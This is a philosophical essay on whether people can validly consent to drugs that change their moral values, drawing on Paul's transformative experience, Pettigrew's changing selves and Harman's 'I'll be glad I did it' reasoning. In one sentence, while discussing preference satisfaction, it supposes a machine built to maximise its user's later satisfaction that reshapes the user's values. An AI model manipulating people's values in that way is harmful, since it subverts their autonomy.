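Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, tested whether ordinary people care how moral enhancement is done. Of 384 Americans recruited online, they kept the 293 who passed a comprehension check. Each participant read about a 13-year-old bully and a four-week programme to increase his empathy. In one version he took a daily pill based on the hormone oxytocin, and in the other he played a video game every day. Both versions described the programme as equally safe and effective. The researchers also varied whether the participant's own child was the bully or the victim.

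Participants rated the programme from 0 (a bad idea) to 100 (a good idea). They rated the video game 42 points higher than the pill, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. The gap was 45 points when the programme was compulsory for the bully, 43 when it was compulsory for all children, and 27 when it was compulsory for children who might become bullies. Participants were also about 13 points more willing to require the pill when the bully was someone else's child.

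Of the 202 comments that gave reasons against a programme, 68 said that drugs were the wrong way to deal with the problem. Another 36 called the programme superficial, for instance because it treated symptoms rather than causes. Some participants worried about the pill's safety despite what they had read, so part of the gap may exist because they did not believe the story.

Specker and colleagues conclude that means matter morally, but their results show only that people think so, and not that people object to bypassing reasoning in particular. The researchers didn't say that the video game worked by giving the boy reasons, and a game could train his reactions with as little reasoning as a pill involves. Adults were also deciding on the boy's behalf. The researchers came closest to the judge's situation when they asked participants whether they would join the programme themselves, and willingness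 was 39 points higher for the game. Many patients would probably want to know how a treatment works as well as what it does, so a doctor who follows the most personal test of disclosure should tell them.

### What consent can restore

If the judge takes the pill knowingly, his new attitude results from his own decision, which would not be true if someone had slipped it into his coffee. He can also explain that he no longer feels the aversion because he thought it unjust and took steps to get rid of it, which is a better explanation than most people can give for attitudes they picked up in childhood.

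With some planning, he can also keep a good deal of control. He could start with a low dose, ask a colleague to watch for changes he might miss, and stop the pill for a few weeks before deciding whether to continue. If its effects faded during the break, that would partly answer Gaus's worry about decisions the treatment has already influenced, but the break wouldn't help if the effects were permanent.

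Consenting in advance to a change of attitude can't replace being persuaded by the reasons for it. Shaw imagines someone who hears an argument that a profitable plan is wrong and wishes she could go on believing otherwise. She can't reject the conclusion just because it is inconvenient, but she could have rejected it if she had found the argument unpersuasive. A pill, by contrast, works equally well whether or not the change it produces is justified.

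Suppose the judge distrusts a police officer who often testifies in his court. He decides that this is mere dislike and takes a pill to remove it, but the officer has been lying. A friend who tried to argue him out of his distrust would have had to discuss the officer's record, and the lies might have come to light. The pill removes the distrust and also the judge's main reason to look into that record. He could understand everything about the pill and consent freely, and still lose a chance to discover that his distrust was justified.

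Bypassing reasoning therefore does the least damage when a person has already done the reasoning and only his feelings haven't changed to match, which is how the judge describes his racial aversion. It does more damage when he wants the drug to answer the question for him. A man who can't decide whether he owes anything to strangers abroad might take a drug that makes him feel sure that he does. His consent to the drug can be valid. But if someone later asks why he owes those strangers anything, the only reasons he has worked out for himself are his reasons for taking the drug.

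## Whether anyone can know what they are agreeing to become

A man who takes a drug to feel sure that he has duties to strangers doesn't know what it will be like to live with that conviction. His doctor can warn him that he may become more generous, but he may not understand what that means until it happens. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot assess some experiences until they have had them, and that this undermines the usual way of choosing rationally.

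### Vampires and other transformations

Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can change someone. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person what something is like when she could not have learned it any other way. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) illustrates this with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows everything about light and the eye but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She learns what red looks like only when she leaves the room and sees it.

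A personally transformative experience changes what it is like to be someone, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is epistemically transformative but rarely changes anyone's life. According to Paul, having a first child is usually both epistemically and personally transformative.

In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. You would be immortal and very strong, and you would live on the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and family have already become vampires and say it is fabulous, but when you ask for details, they tell you that no mere human could understand. Their enthusiasm is hard to interpret, because they now have vampires' tastes and you don't.

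### Where the calculation stops

Standard decision theory tells people to choose the option with the highest expected value. For each option, you list the possible outcomes, multiply the probability of each (p) by how good it would be for you (v), and add up the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Paul applies this to a choice between pineapple and durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to eating ice cream beside a sewer. Suppose that pineapple is worth 6 to you and that 60% of people love durian while 40% hate it (all numbers here are invented). If loving durian would be worth 10 to you and hating it −10, its expected value is 2 and pineapple is the better choice. If loving it would be worth 20 and hating it −5, its expected value is 10 and durian is the better choice.

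A bigger survey would make the 60% more accurate, but you still wouldn't know how much you would love or hate the taste. Paul argues that you can't put a value on either experience before you try the fruit, so you can't complete the calculation. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which a gambler knows what each prize is worth to him but not which he will win.

Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know the probabilities, such as "maximin", which favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul replies that these rules also need values. This reply is too strong for a choice of what to eat for breakfast, since maximin needs only a ranking and anyone can tell that a disgusting fruit is worse than a pleasant one. It is more convincing for the choice to become a parent, because someone without children can't easily rank the worst of family life against the worst of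 a childless one. She may know how much money and sleep she would lose, but what it is like to be a parent could matter enough to outweigh both.

A personal transformation also changes your preferences. Even if you could learn beforehand how you would value blood as a vampire, you would have to decide whether your current preferences or your future ones should count.

### Can anyone rationally choose a new moral outlook?

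Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply Paul's reasoning to enhancement. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A choice is rational only if the person considers enough relevant information.
2. Nobody can get enough information about a transformative experience before having it.
3. Some enhancements are transformative experiences or lead to them.
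4. It is therefore sometimes impossible to choose an enhancement rationally.

They define a rational choice as one that serves the person's own values. They support the first premise with the example of a game show in which a contestant who wants money must choose between a fluffy orange box and a shiny purple one. Colour and texture don't help him choose until the host reveals that purple boxes always contain the larger prize. The premise seems right, but the example also shows that a rational choice may require very little information, since the contestant can rationally choose the purple box without knowing what it is like to be rich.

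The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Lyreskog and McKeown treat as true by definition. They distinguish information that a person merely lacks for now from information that an unenhanced person could never have, because she can't conceive of the enhanced state. Their example is the "overview effect", a change in outlook that many astronauts report after seeing the Earth from space. Nobody could describe it before the 1960s. Astronauts can now read their predecessors' accounts, yet the experience still seems to transform them.

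One of those accounts is Buzz Aldrin's. After returning from the Moon, he found no project he thought worth committing to, and he struggled with alcoholism for many years. A trainee who reads this learns something important about whether to go, even if she still can't imagine the view. She may have no way to know beforehand what the experience is like, but its effects on people's lives were unknown only because nobody had cataloged them, and researchers have since collected some of that information. Similarly, Lyreskog and McKeown point out that nobody has ever had an IQ of 500. If a few people did, others could at least observe how it affected their lives, such as whether they kept their friends.

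Whether the third premise holds depends on how large the change is. Lyreskog and McKeown quote a person diagnosed with psychopathy, who says they feel emotions at between zero and two on a dial where most people would feel them at seven or eight. Someone with no conscience who acquired one would probably discover a kind of experience that was new to them. Lyreskog and McKeown think an ordinary person might undergo a similar change if she came to care about all humanity as she does about her family. But she already knows what it is like to love her family, so the feeling would be familiar, though having it for every stranger in the news might not be.

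Propranolol falls far short of this, since it left volunteers' stated warmth towards other races unchanged. Psilocybin is a better candidate. Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and Askari analysed a trial in which healthy volunteers took a single dose or a placebo, in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*. Feelings of unity and boundlessness during the session accounted for some of the changes in values. They found no significant effect on personality, although the trial may have been too small to detect one.

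Lyreskog and McKeown suggest that refusing an enhancement can still be rational, because the person knows the life she is keeping. But by Paul's reasoning, she would also need to know what the enhanced life would be like in order to compare the two. Knowing how much you like pineapple doesn't tell you whether it would be a better breakfast than a fruit you have never tasted. Paul therefore says that people can't rationally choose or refuse parenthood on the basis of what it would be like.

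### What other people can report

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can often estimate how much they would like a new experience from its resemblance to others they have had. For example, someone who brought up a much younger brother knows a good deal about parenthood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul answers that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. If so, the same treatment could be transformative for one patient and not for another.

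Dougherty and colleagues also imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look without knowing what you will see. Paul accepts that people can choose rationally on grounds like these, but says they are then no longer choosing based on what the experience would be like for them. She imagines Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy, deciding against one only because childless people score higher for well-being on average. Paul finds this bizarre because Sally's own feelings play no part in the decision.

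Averages can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all women who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't say that her chance is a half. Someone considering a drug that changes values may not even know which of his traits would affect how he experiences the change.

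Former patients may be most useful when they report what they now do, rather than how glad they are. A vampire's rating of his new life reflects his new tastes, but a human can use her present values to judge the fact that he never sees daylight. Reports of behavior are especially relevant to moral enhancement, because the main reason for it is usually how the person will treat others. If a pill made a judge fairer, defendants would benefit regardless of what fairness felt like to him. Paul deliberately leaves such moral considerations out of her discussion of parenthood.

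Another solution Paul offers is to choose an experience in order to discover what it is like and who you will become. In a review of her book *Transformative Experience*, Bykvist (2015) points out that the discovery must then have value whether the experience turns out to be good or bad. Lyreskog and McKeown accept that curiosity can make such a choice rational, but say that advocates of enhancement seldom offer it as a reason. Curiosity would be a poor reason for a judge, whose experiment on himself would also affect the people he sentences. It also doesn't help someone choose between two experiences that would both transform her.

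### Consent without full understanding

Even if Paul is right about rational choice, valid consent may require less. Jacobs points out that any mind-altering medicine is epistemically transformative for a patient who has never taken it, and so is the pain of a first bone marrow donation. If that invalidated consent, doctors would have to give up much of ordinary medicine. It is harder to say whether people can validly consent to an intervention that is personally transformative.

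The bioethicists Smith and Sisti note that people validly agree to marry or move house without being able to fully imagine the result. Jacobs replies that a spouse doesn't have a doctor's professional duties towards a vulnerable patient. Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, adds that relationships change people gradually, and that someone who dislikes a new city can move back. A psychedelic session, by contrast, can change a person in an afternoon, and she may not be able to reverse the change.

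Villiger nevertheless thinks that many patients can give informed consent to psychedelic treatment. He adapts Rachel McKinnon's argument that someone who knows that life without gender transition will almost certainly be miserable can rationally choose to transition without knowing what it will be like. A severely depressed patient likewise knows that she wants to escape her present outlook. Villiger cites a meta-analysis in which 57% of patients responded to psychedelic treatment. In studies at two research centres, 0.9% of participants had negative symptoms after their sessions.

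But that 0.9% doesn't measure unwelcome changes in values. Jacobs cites an early analysis of psilocybin studies in which 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5% said for the worse. These figures are more relevant to someone worried about becoming a different person, although the participants were judging by the values they had when they answered.

Villiger's argument is also weaker for people who aren't desperate. In one trial, smokers who had tried to quit an average of seven times took psilocybin, and many later said that quitting was one of its least important effects. Villiger concludes that they understood little about what the treatment would mean for them, and suggests that smokers try more predictable methods first.

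### How medicine is adapting

Smith and Sisti propose an "enhanced" consent process for psychedelic treatment. Doctors would tell patients that they may feel a loss of self, and may become more spiritual even if they aren't spiritual now. Smith and Appelbaum suggest arranging for patients to talk with former patients. Jacobs would also warn patients that the illness they sought treatment for may later seem comparatively unimportant. Villiger wants doctors to explain that the transformation is part of how the treatment works, not just a side effect. He also sees a risk in testimonials, since psychedelics may amplify whatever a patient has learned to expect.

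Jacobs doesn't think these steps let a patient know whether the treatment fits her values. He argues that nobody can require full informed consent here because it is impossible, and that medicine already proceeds without it in emergencies. The comparison with emergencies is weak for most patients, because someone like a smoker can try something else, unlike an unconscious accident victim who can't wait.

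Kidney specialists have begun to discuss the same problem. *Vampire Problems in Pediatric Kidney Transplantation* (Thiel and Goldberg, 2026) describes families who felt unprepared for life after a child's transplant despite extensive education. One adolescent who used to be shy had become outspoken and no longer knew what their personality was. Thiel and Goldberg recommend that doctors admit what they can't predict, put families in touch with other families, and ask them after the transplant what they wish they had known. But some families were surprised by how much care a transplant requires, or hadn't understood that it is not a cure. Those facts were known beforehand, and better explanations might have conveyed them.

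Implants also raise the question of how long consent lasts. In March 2026 China approved an implanted brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into commands for a machine, for routine clinical use. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) distinguish whether a patient's consent was valid at the start from whether it still has authority once the device has become part of how she acts. They worry that a user may come to depend on the device, so that her earlier agreement to its removal no longer settles whether it should be removed. They propose regular meetings at which she can reconsider. Zhao and Lin don't think transformative experience alone makes implants special, because serious illness and childbirth can transform people too.

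Gerardi and Xinaris (2025), in *Beyond human limits*, would reserve some enhancements for people who completely understand the risks. If that includes knowing what the change is like, nobody would qualify, because nobody can know this beforehand. Lyreskog and McKeown reject a general ban, since people are free to become parents without knowing what it will be like. They would prefer to give patients more help with the decision.

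### What the judge can find out

The judge with the racial aversion is in a better position than Mary. He doesn't feel the aversion towards white defendants, so he already knows what it is like to hear a case without it. If the pill does only what he wants, it may not be transformative for him.

| What the judge wants to know | Whether he can know it beforehand |
|---|---|
| Whether the pill makes judges' sentences fairer | Not yet, but a trial could show it |
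| Whether it also weakens anger at cruelty or affection for relatives | Not yet, but long-term studies and patients' families could provide evidence |
| Whether he will respond as other people did | Only roughly, since he may differ from them in ways nobody has studied |
| What it is like to hear a case without the aversion | Largely, from his other cases |
| What it would be like to hold very different values | Probably not |

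The most serious gaps in what the judge can know about propranolol are therefore due to missing evidence. He could reasonably wait for better studies, or agree to a short trial at a low dose and decide again afterwards. Villiger's argument gives him less reason to hurry than it gives a depressed patient, because the defendants suffer from his aversion more than he does. Their suffering is still a good reason to look for a remedy, which might be as simple as having a colleague review his sentences.

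A harder case is a pill that deepens a judge's compassion until he stops caring about treating like cases alike. He can't know beforehand what it would be like to find his present rulings heartless. But he could look at the sentences given by judges who had taken the pill. If they punished similar offenders very differently, he would have good reason to refuse it, given his present values, without having to imagine how those judges felt.

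## Whose values should decide, the present self's or the future self's

Suppose the judge studies those sentences and talks to the judges' families until he knows exactly what the compassion pill would do to him. He still has to decide whether to assess the change by his current values or by the ones he would have afterwards.

Decision theorists use a number called a utility to represent how much a person values an outcome. The judge's utilities (all invented) are these:

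| | Value to the present judge | Value to the judge a year later |
|---|---|---|
| He takes the pill | 3 | 9 |
| He refuses the pill | 6 | 6 |

The 9 is for a judge whom the pill has changed, and the 6 below it is for one who refused the pill and kept his old values. The present judge thinks the pill would corrupt his office, but the changed judge would be delighted to have taken it. Economists sometimes treat one person as several selves when they model his welfare, and Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, ask which of those selves has authority.

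### Choosing by present values

The simplest answer is that the judge should use the values he has when he decides. By those values, taking the pill is worth 3 and refusing is worth 6, so he should refuse.

An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit makes this answer attractive. In the version in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), a young nineteenth-century Russian count expects to inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and wants the peasants to have the land, but he has watched other young socialists lose their ideals. He therefore signs a document that will transfer the land when his father dies. Only his wife can void it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. By the time his father dies years later, the count has become thoroughly bourgeois, and he asks her to void the document.

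Parfit thinks she should refuse. This is puzzling because someone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit's explanation is that the older count is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the younger one, so the older count can't release her, just as a son can't release his father from a promise to his mother.

The young count treats his future values as a danger, and many readers side with him. But some of them may be siding with the peasants rather than with him, and the wife's promise also matters regardless of anyone's values. The case shows that an earlier self may sometimes bind a later one, but not that later values count for nothing.

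Present values also seem to deserve priority in cases of temptation. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that, once he logs on, he will want to stay for thirty. After he logs off, he will wish he had stayed for only five. His wish to stay longer lasts half an hour and conflicts with what he wants before and after, whereas the changed judge's compassion might last for the rest of his life. And if people always had to keep to the plan that looked best when they made it, a twenty-year-old could decide how she would live at sixty.

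### Choosing by later values

Later preferences should decide some choices. Pettigrew imagines ordering ice cream on Monday for delivery on Friday. If you prefer lemon sorbet on Monday but dark chocolate on Friday, you should order chocolate. By the same reasoning, the judge should take the pill, because 9 is more than 6.

But the judge has a different later self for each option. Suppose the changed judge would rate a life without the pill at only 1. That rating shouldn't count against refusing, because if the judge refuses, nobody with that opinion will ever exist. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, discusses someone who will prefer being single if he marries and prefer being married if he stays single. If he tries to do what his later self will prefer, each choice gives him a reason to switch to the other. Bykvist concludes that how you would have felt about a life is irrelevant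 if you never lead it. The table therefore includes only what each later judge thinks of the life he is living.

A later self may know more, which is one reason to defer to him. Some philosophers hold that a person's values are his opinions about what is objectively good, so a change of values can be a discovery. If you know that tomorrow's forecast will leave you 70% confident of rain on Saturday, you should be 70% confident already. But Pettigrew points out that this reasoning doesn't hold for every change of mind. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will feel sure he is floating in outer space, but that gives him no reason to believe it now.

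The judge would need to know which of these the pill resembles. If it helped him notice suffering he had overlooked, he might be better informed afterward. If it only made pity feel more important, his later confidence would be no better evidence than the belief about outer space. His later delight wouldn't settle the matter, because a pill that made him enjoy taking bribes could also leave him delighted.

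### One preference that never changes

Perhaps the judge's deepest preferences would stay the same, and only the things that satisfy them would change. Pettigrew describes a person who prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at twenty and the reverse at ninety. She has wanted physical pleasure all along, but the rollercoaster now makes her feel sick.

It is harder to identify something the judge would want both before and after the pill. He might say "justice", but he now thinks justice means treating like cases alike, and after the pill he would think that heartless. Pettigrew suggests that the most natural candidate is a desire to get whatever one prefers at the time. On that view, we should assess each moment of the judge's life by how well it satisfies the preferences he has at that moment. For the year after the decision, the pill then comes out ahead by 9 to 6.

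One of Pettigrew's two objections concerns Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but takes no pleasure in writing and knows she will stop caring about the novel once she finishes it. She never gets what she wants at the time she wants it, so on this view she shouldn't write the novel. Yet it seems perfectly rational to work for years towards something you value.

The other objection is that this view makes it too easy to abandon one's values. It implies that people in an oppressive society could improve their lives by learning to approve of the oppression, and that this might even be better for them than reducing it. Similarly, a machine built to maximise its user's later satisfaction could change the user's values instead of improving their circumstances.

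A related dispute concerns how well a person's life is going at a particular time. In *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* (Moreno 2025), the example, which comes from Thomas Nagel, is a man who prefers adventure when he is young and quiet when he is old. He has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age:

| | His adventurous youth | His quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the young man | 10 | −5 |
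| Value to the old man | −3 | 7 |

Bykvist holds that only the 10 and the 7 matter to how well off the man is at each time, because they are each self's rating of its own time. Moreno replies that the young man's −5 for the quiet life could mean two things. He may mean only that he would hate a quiet life now, as someone who loves grapes might say that a life without them would be awful. The grape lover doesn't care whether he eats grapes at eighty, and a −5 of this kind can be ignored. Or the young man may truly mind that he will end up living quietly. In that case, Moreno argues, his future affects how well his life is going even while he is young.

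The judge's commitment to equal treatment is of the second sort. He cares how defendants will be treated in ten years' time, even if his own values have changed by then, and he doesn't see the commitment as a taste that his later self is free to drop. Deferring to later preferences makes sense for ice cream because few people care on Monday which flavour they will enjoy on Friday, but most people do care which moral values they will hold later.

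### Preferences about preferences

Edna Ullmann-Margalit, one of the first philosophers to write about such choices, suggested something close to letting second-order preferences decide. Pettigrew illustrates this with Giang, who values seriousness and does not value frivolity, but would like to care about frivolity a little more. His friend Gail has the balance he wants, and he knows that her attitudes will influence his if he spends more time with her, so it seems reasonable for him to do so.

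This answer also works well for the judge's racial aversion, because he would still be glad afterwards to have lost it. It works badly for the compassion pill because his second-order preferences would probably change too. People usually decide which preferences to have by consulting what they care about. Today the judge cares about consistency, so he wants to keep pity in check. Once he cares most about suffering, the same reflection will make him glad that he feels so much pity and suspicious of any wish to feel less. The present and future judge would each endorse his own preferences, so they would disagree in their second-order preferences as well.

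A person could appeal to third-order preferences, meaning preferences about which second-order preferences to have, but those might change too. His second-order preferences could even oppose whatever he wants at the time. For example, a childless man might wish he wanted children and then, as a father, wish he had never wanted them.

Pettigrew also asks why second-order preferences should take priority when they conflict with first-order ones. A man who loves romantic novels may wish he preferred Virginia Woolf. He could resolve the conflict by learning to like Woolf or by giving up the snobbish wish. Reflection can help him choose, but his opinion of his tastes isn't necessarily a better guide than the tastes themselves.

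Strohmaier (2021), in a review of Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks higher-order preferences deserve more than the three pages Pettigrew spends on them. The complaint is fair because, even if these preferences can't settle every case, a person who wants his values to change is in a very different position from one who dreads it. Someone asking for his consent should find out whether he wants the change or dreads it.

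### Averaging over selves

Richard Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate, he says that his current self makes decisions on behalf of the selves that make up Richard Pettigrew, and will later hand that power to the next self. On this view, he owes his later selves' values some consideration because the decision affects them, though he may give his present values more weight.

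The rule has two steps. The utility of an outcome is the weighted average of the utilities that the selves in that outcome assign to it:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Each u is how much one self values the outcome, each w is the weight given to that self, and the weights add up to 1. The person then uses these weighted averages to calculate each option's expected value.

For the judge, let w be the weight on his present self, so that 1 − w is the weight on his later self.

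- Taking the pill scores 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w.
- Refusing scores 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6.

If w is the weight the judge puts on his present self, taking the pill scores 9 − 6w and refusing scores 6, so he should take it if w is below 0.5. For example, the pill scores 6.6 at a weight of 0.4, so he should take it, but 5.4 at a weight of 0.6, so he should refuse.

Uncertainty can change the result. Suppose the pill has a two-in-three chance of changing him, and if it doesn't, he still rates the pill at 3. With w at 0.4, taking it now scores ⅔ × 6.6 + ⅓ × 3 = 5.4, so he should refuse.

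Pettigrew averages the selves' values but uses only the present self's probabilities. He argues that all the selves want accurate beliefs, so none can complain if the present self makes the best estimate it can from the evidence. But a later self could complain if the present self considered only its own values. Pettigrew chooses an average because he thinks a compromise should be as close as possible to the various selves' values.

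The rule has an awkward feature that is easiest to see with two people. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura would rate the biography 3 and the drama −5, and is 75% sure it is the biography. Noni would rate the biography −5 and the drama 3, and is 75% sure it is the drama. Each therefore expects the trip to be worth 1, so each prefers it to staying at home, which is worth 0. But their average rating is −1 whichever film it is, so by that measure they should stay at home.

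The same thing can happen with one person's selves, so the rule's advice may depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Pettigrew proposes describing them in enough detail to cover everything that any of the selves cares about. "The judge takes the pill" would be too crude, since both of the judge's selves care about which defendants get which sentences.

### Putting two selves on one scale

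The calculation also assumes that a 9 for the changed judge means as much as a 9 for the present one. Suppose someone doubles all the changed judge's numbers, so that having taken the pill is worth 18 to him instead of 9. This doesn't change his preferences, but taking the pill now scores 3w + 18(1 − w) = 18 − 15w, which is more than 6 whenever w is below 0.8. If the judge has set w at 0.6, the doubling changes the result from refusing the pill to taking it.

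The changed judge's choices don't show whether 9 or 18 is right. Decision theorists measure a person's utilities by offering gambles. If the judge is indifferent between an outcome and a coin toss between his best and worst outcomes, that outcome's utility is halfway between theirs. The gambles show the relative spacing of his utilities but don't fix a zero or a unit, much as the same temperatures can be written in Celsius or Fahrenheit. To average the two judges' utilities, we first have to put them on the same scale, as we would with a Celsius and a Fahrenheit reading.

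Pettigrew examines several ways to compare utilities between selves. One is to score each self's worst outcome 0 and its best 1. But then a man who imagined worse and worse tortures would raise the utility of his lemon ice cream, because it would be further from his new worst outcome. Another method, from the economist John Harsanyi, is to imagine being each self in turn and ask which life you would rather have. That requires the present self to imagine the changed self accurately, and Paul doubts that anyone can do this before a transformative experience.

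A third method looks for things that the person values equally before and after the change. When the judge says that chess matters to him as much as ever, he probably means that it adds as much to his life as before. This matches the size of the units on his old and new scales but not their zero points. Adding 5 to all the changed judge's numbers would not change how much chess adds, but it would raise taking the pill from 9 to 14 while refusing stayed at 6.

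Pettigrew settles on comparing differences in value. Suppose the judge now values the compassionate life at 3 points and sees a gap of 6 points between keeping his job and losing it. If the pill would raise the value he places on the compassionate life by as much as that gap, he would then value it at 3 + 6 = 9. If the rise would be as large as a gap of 15 points, he would value it at 18. Each comparison gives one number, and two comparisons, for suitable outcomes, are enough to fix the changed judge's whole scale.

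This is probably the best of the four methods, but somebody still has to make the comparison. The present judge hasn't felt the rise, and the changed judge has to remember how strongly he used to care about things he no longer values. An honest answer might be "between 9 and 18", which puts the threshold for w roughly between 0.5 and 0.8. A judge whose w is 0.3 or 0.9 could then decide without knowing the exact figure, but one whose w is 0.6 could not.

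### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few limits on how much weight people give each of their selves, and he doesn't require the weights to be equal. Equal weights would bring back the problem of abandoning one's values too easily. If each year of the judge's life counted the same and he had three times as many years ahead of him as behind him, the changed judge's values would easily outweigh the present judge's.

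Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present values, at least on the matters that bear on the decision. This makes it harder to justify abandoning one's values just because the new ones would rate the result more highly. If the changed judge became a fanatic who rated the pill at 1,000, his values would also be further from the present judge's, so they would deserve less weight.

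Past selves can count too. Pettigrew argues that people who justly benefit from certain sacrifices should give some weight to the preferences of whoever made them, including their own earlier selves. Suppose the judge spent years studying law at night because he believed in equal treatment, and he now enjoys the career this made possible. If his younger self would have rated the pill as he does now, giving that self's preferences any weight counts against taking it.

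In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) argues that Pettigrew's approach gives people little practical guidance. In one example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Whether the averaging rule favours signing depends on how much weight his present and future selves are given, so the rule alone can't tell him what to do.

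Pettigrew accepts in the book that the rule leaves the weights open, but he says decision theorists can still help people choose them by suggesting what to consider. For example, Fernando can reasonably give less weight to a retired self whose values are far from his own, and sign for that reason.

Burri then reverses the case, so that Fernanda wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. If closeness of values decides, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks she could reasonably give her later self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's rule allows this, since Fernanda can choose her own weights, but the moral judgment then largely determines her choice. Burri still recommends the book, arguing that no work in decision theory can do much better.

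This objection matters a great deal for moral enhancement, because its purpose is to give people better values than they have now. A committed neo-Nazi offered a pill that would end his hatred could give his reformed self almost no weight, because the two selves' values are so far apart. To correct this, we would have to say that the reformed values are better. That is easy to say about the neo-Nazi, but a Kantian and a follower of Hume would disagree about the judge, and averaging the judge's selves would not settle their disagreement.

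The average also counts the defendants only as far as one of the judge's selves cares about them, but he would owe them a fair hearing whatever weights he chose.

No one else can simply choose the weights for him either. If an official gave the judge the pill because he would later rate it at 9, the official would in effect be setting w at zero. The changed judge cannot give permission before he exists, so a doctor has to ask the present judge, who may give his later self a good deal of weight or none.

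### Acting for values not yet held

All these answers treat the present values and the later ones as two complete sets. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who are partway between them. One is a student who signs up for a music class because she suspects that classical music is worth loving, although it still bores her. She may promise herself chocolate to help her stay awake through a symphony, but she takes the class for the music, whose value she can only partly see.

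Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic". They are provisional, because the student knows she cannot yet defend them adequately and expects to understand them better later. She measures her progress by the standards of the listener she is trying to become. Her later values therefore have a kind of authority over her, but she has to reach them by her own effort. Callard thinks people become parents in much the same way, through a long process of learning to care, so she resists treating parenthood as a single leap from one set of values to another.

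The judge who rates the pill at 3 thinks the change would make him worse, so he is not aspiring to it. Suppose another judge suspects that he is too cold. He visits prisons, talks to the families of people he has sentenced, and notices that some of what he took for impartiality was indifference. Each step gives him a slightly better idea of what compassion is for, and he can stop if it starts to look like favouritism. If he consented to a drug that made those conversations easier, his consent would rest partly on what he had already learned, and not only on a forecast of how pleased he would be. A pill that made him compassionate overnight would give him no chance to find out along the way whether he wanted the change.

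Callard's account is more convincing about music than about moral outlooks in general. Someone joining a cult may also begin with a vague sense that its members have found something valuable, work hard to see what they see, and describe each stage as progress. She is acting for the sake of values she doesn't yet fully hold, and she may be wrong about them. Keeping her old friends and listening to their objections would help her notice if she is, which is presumably why many cults discourage it.

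## Whether approval after the change can justify it

A woman who has joined a cult may say a year later that it was the best thing she ever did. A judge who took the compassion pill might say the same. People normally take such reports seriously because the speakers have lived with the change and can remember life without it. If patients say they are glad they had a knee operation, that is a good reason to expect the operation to help others.

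The patients' approval is evidence because they would have been less likely to approve if the operation had failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all knee operations help. Of the patients who benefit, 90% are glad they had the operation, and so are 30% of the rest. The chance that it helped a patient who is glad is then:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

Her approval raises the chance that the change made her better from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that 95% of the people who take a pill are glad they did, whether it made them better or worse. The same calculation gives 50%, so we learn nothing from their approval. Someone judging after the change may be sincere, but if he would have approved either way, his approval doesn't show that the change was good.

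### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often use the approval they expect to feel later as a reason to act now. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes wondering whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She decides that she should work because she will be glad tomorrow if she does, and this reasoning seems sensible.

She then imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that a baby would make it harder to get a good education, and that she would be a better mother when she is older. But she knows that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. By the same reasoning, she should conceive now, which seems plainly wrong.

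The young mother can be glad later without being mistaken, unlike someone on a drug that leads them to make terrible choices and keeps them happy about those choices. She may understand her situation perfectly well, admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still be glad because she loves this child. Harman thinks that is entirely reasonable.

Harman then spells out the steps between "I'll be glad I did it" and "I should do it":

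1. If the girl has the baby, she will later prefer to have had it, and this preference will be reasonable.
2. If someone expects to have a reasonable preference later, when she will be no worse at judging the matter, she should have that preference now.
3. So the girl should now prefer to have the baby.
4. So she should have it.

Step 2 fails because what it is reasonable to prefer can change over time. Harman calls the step "Reflection for Desires" because it resembles the principle that you should already believe what you know tomorrow's forecast will tell you, but that principle relies on the truth staying the same overnight. The mother has a reason to prefer this life because she loves her child, but the girl does not yet love anyone in that way.

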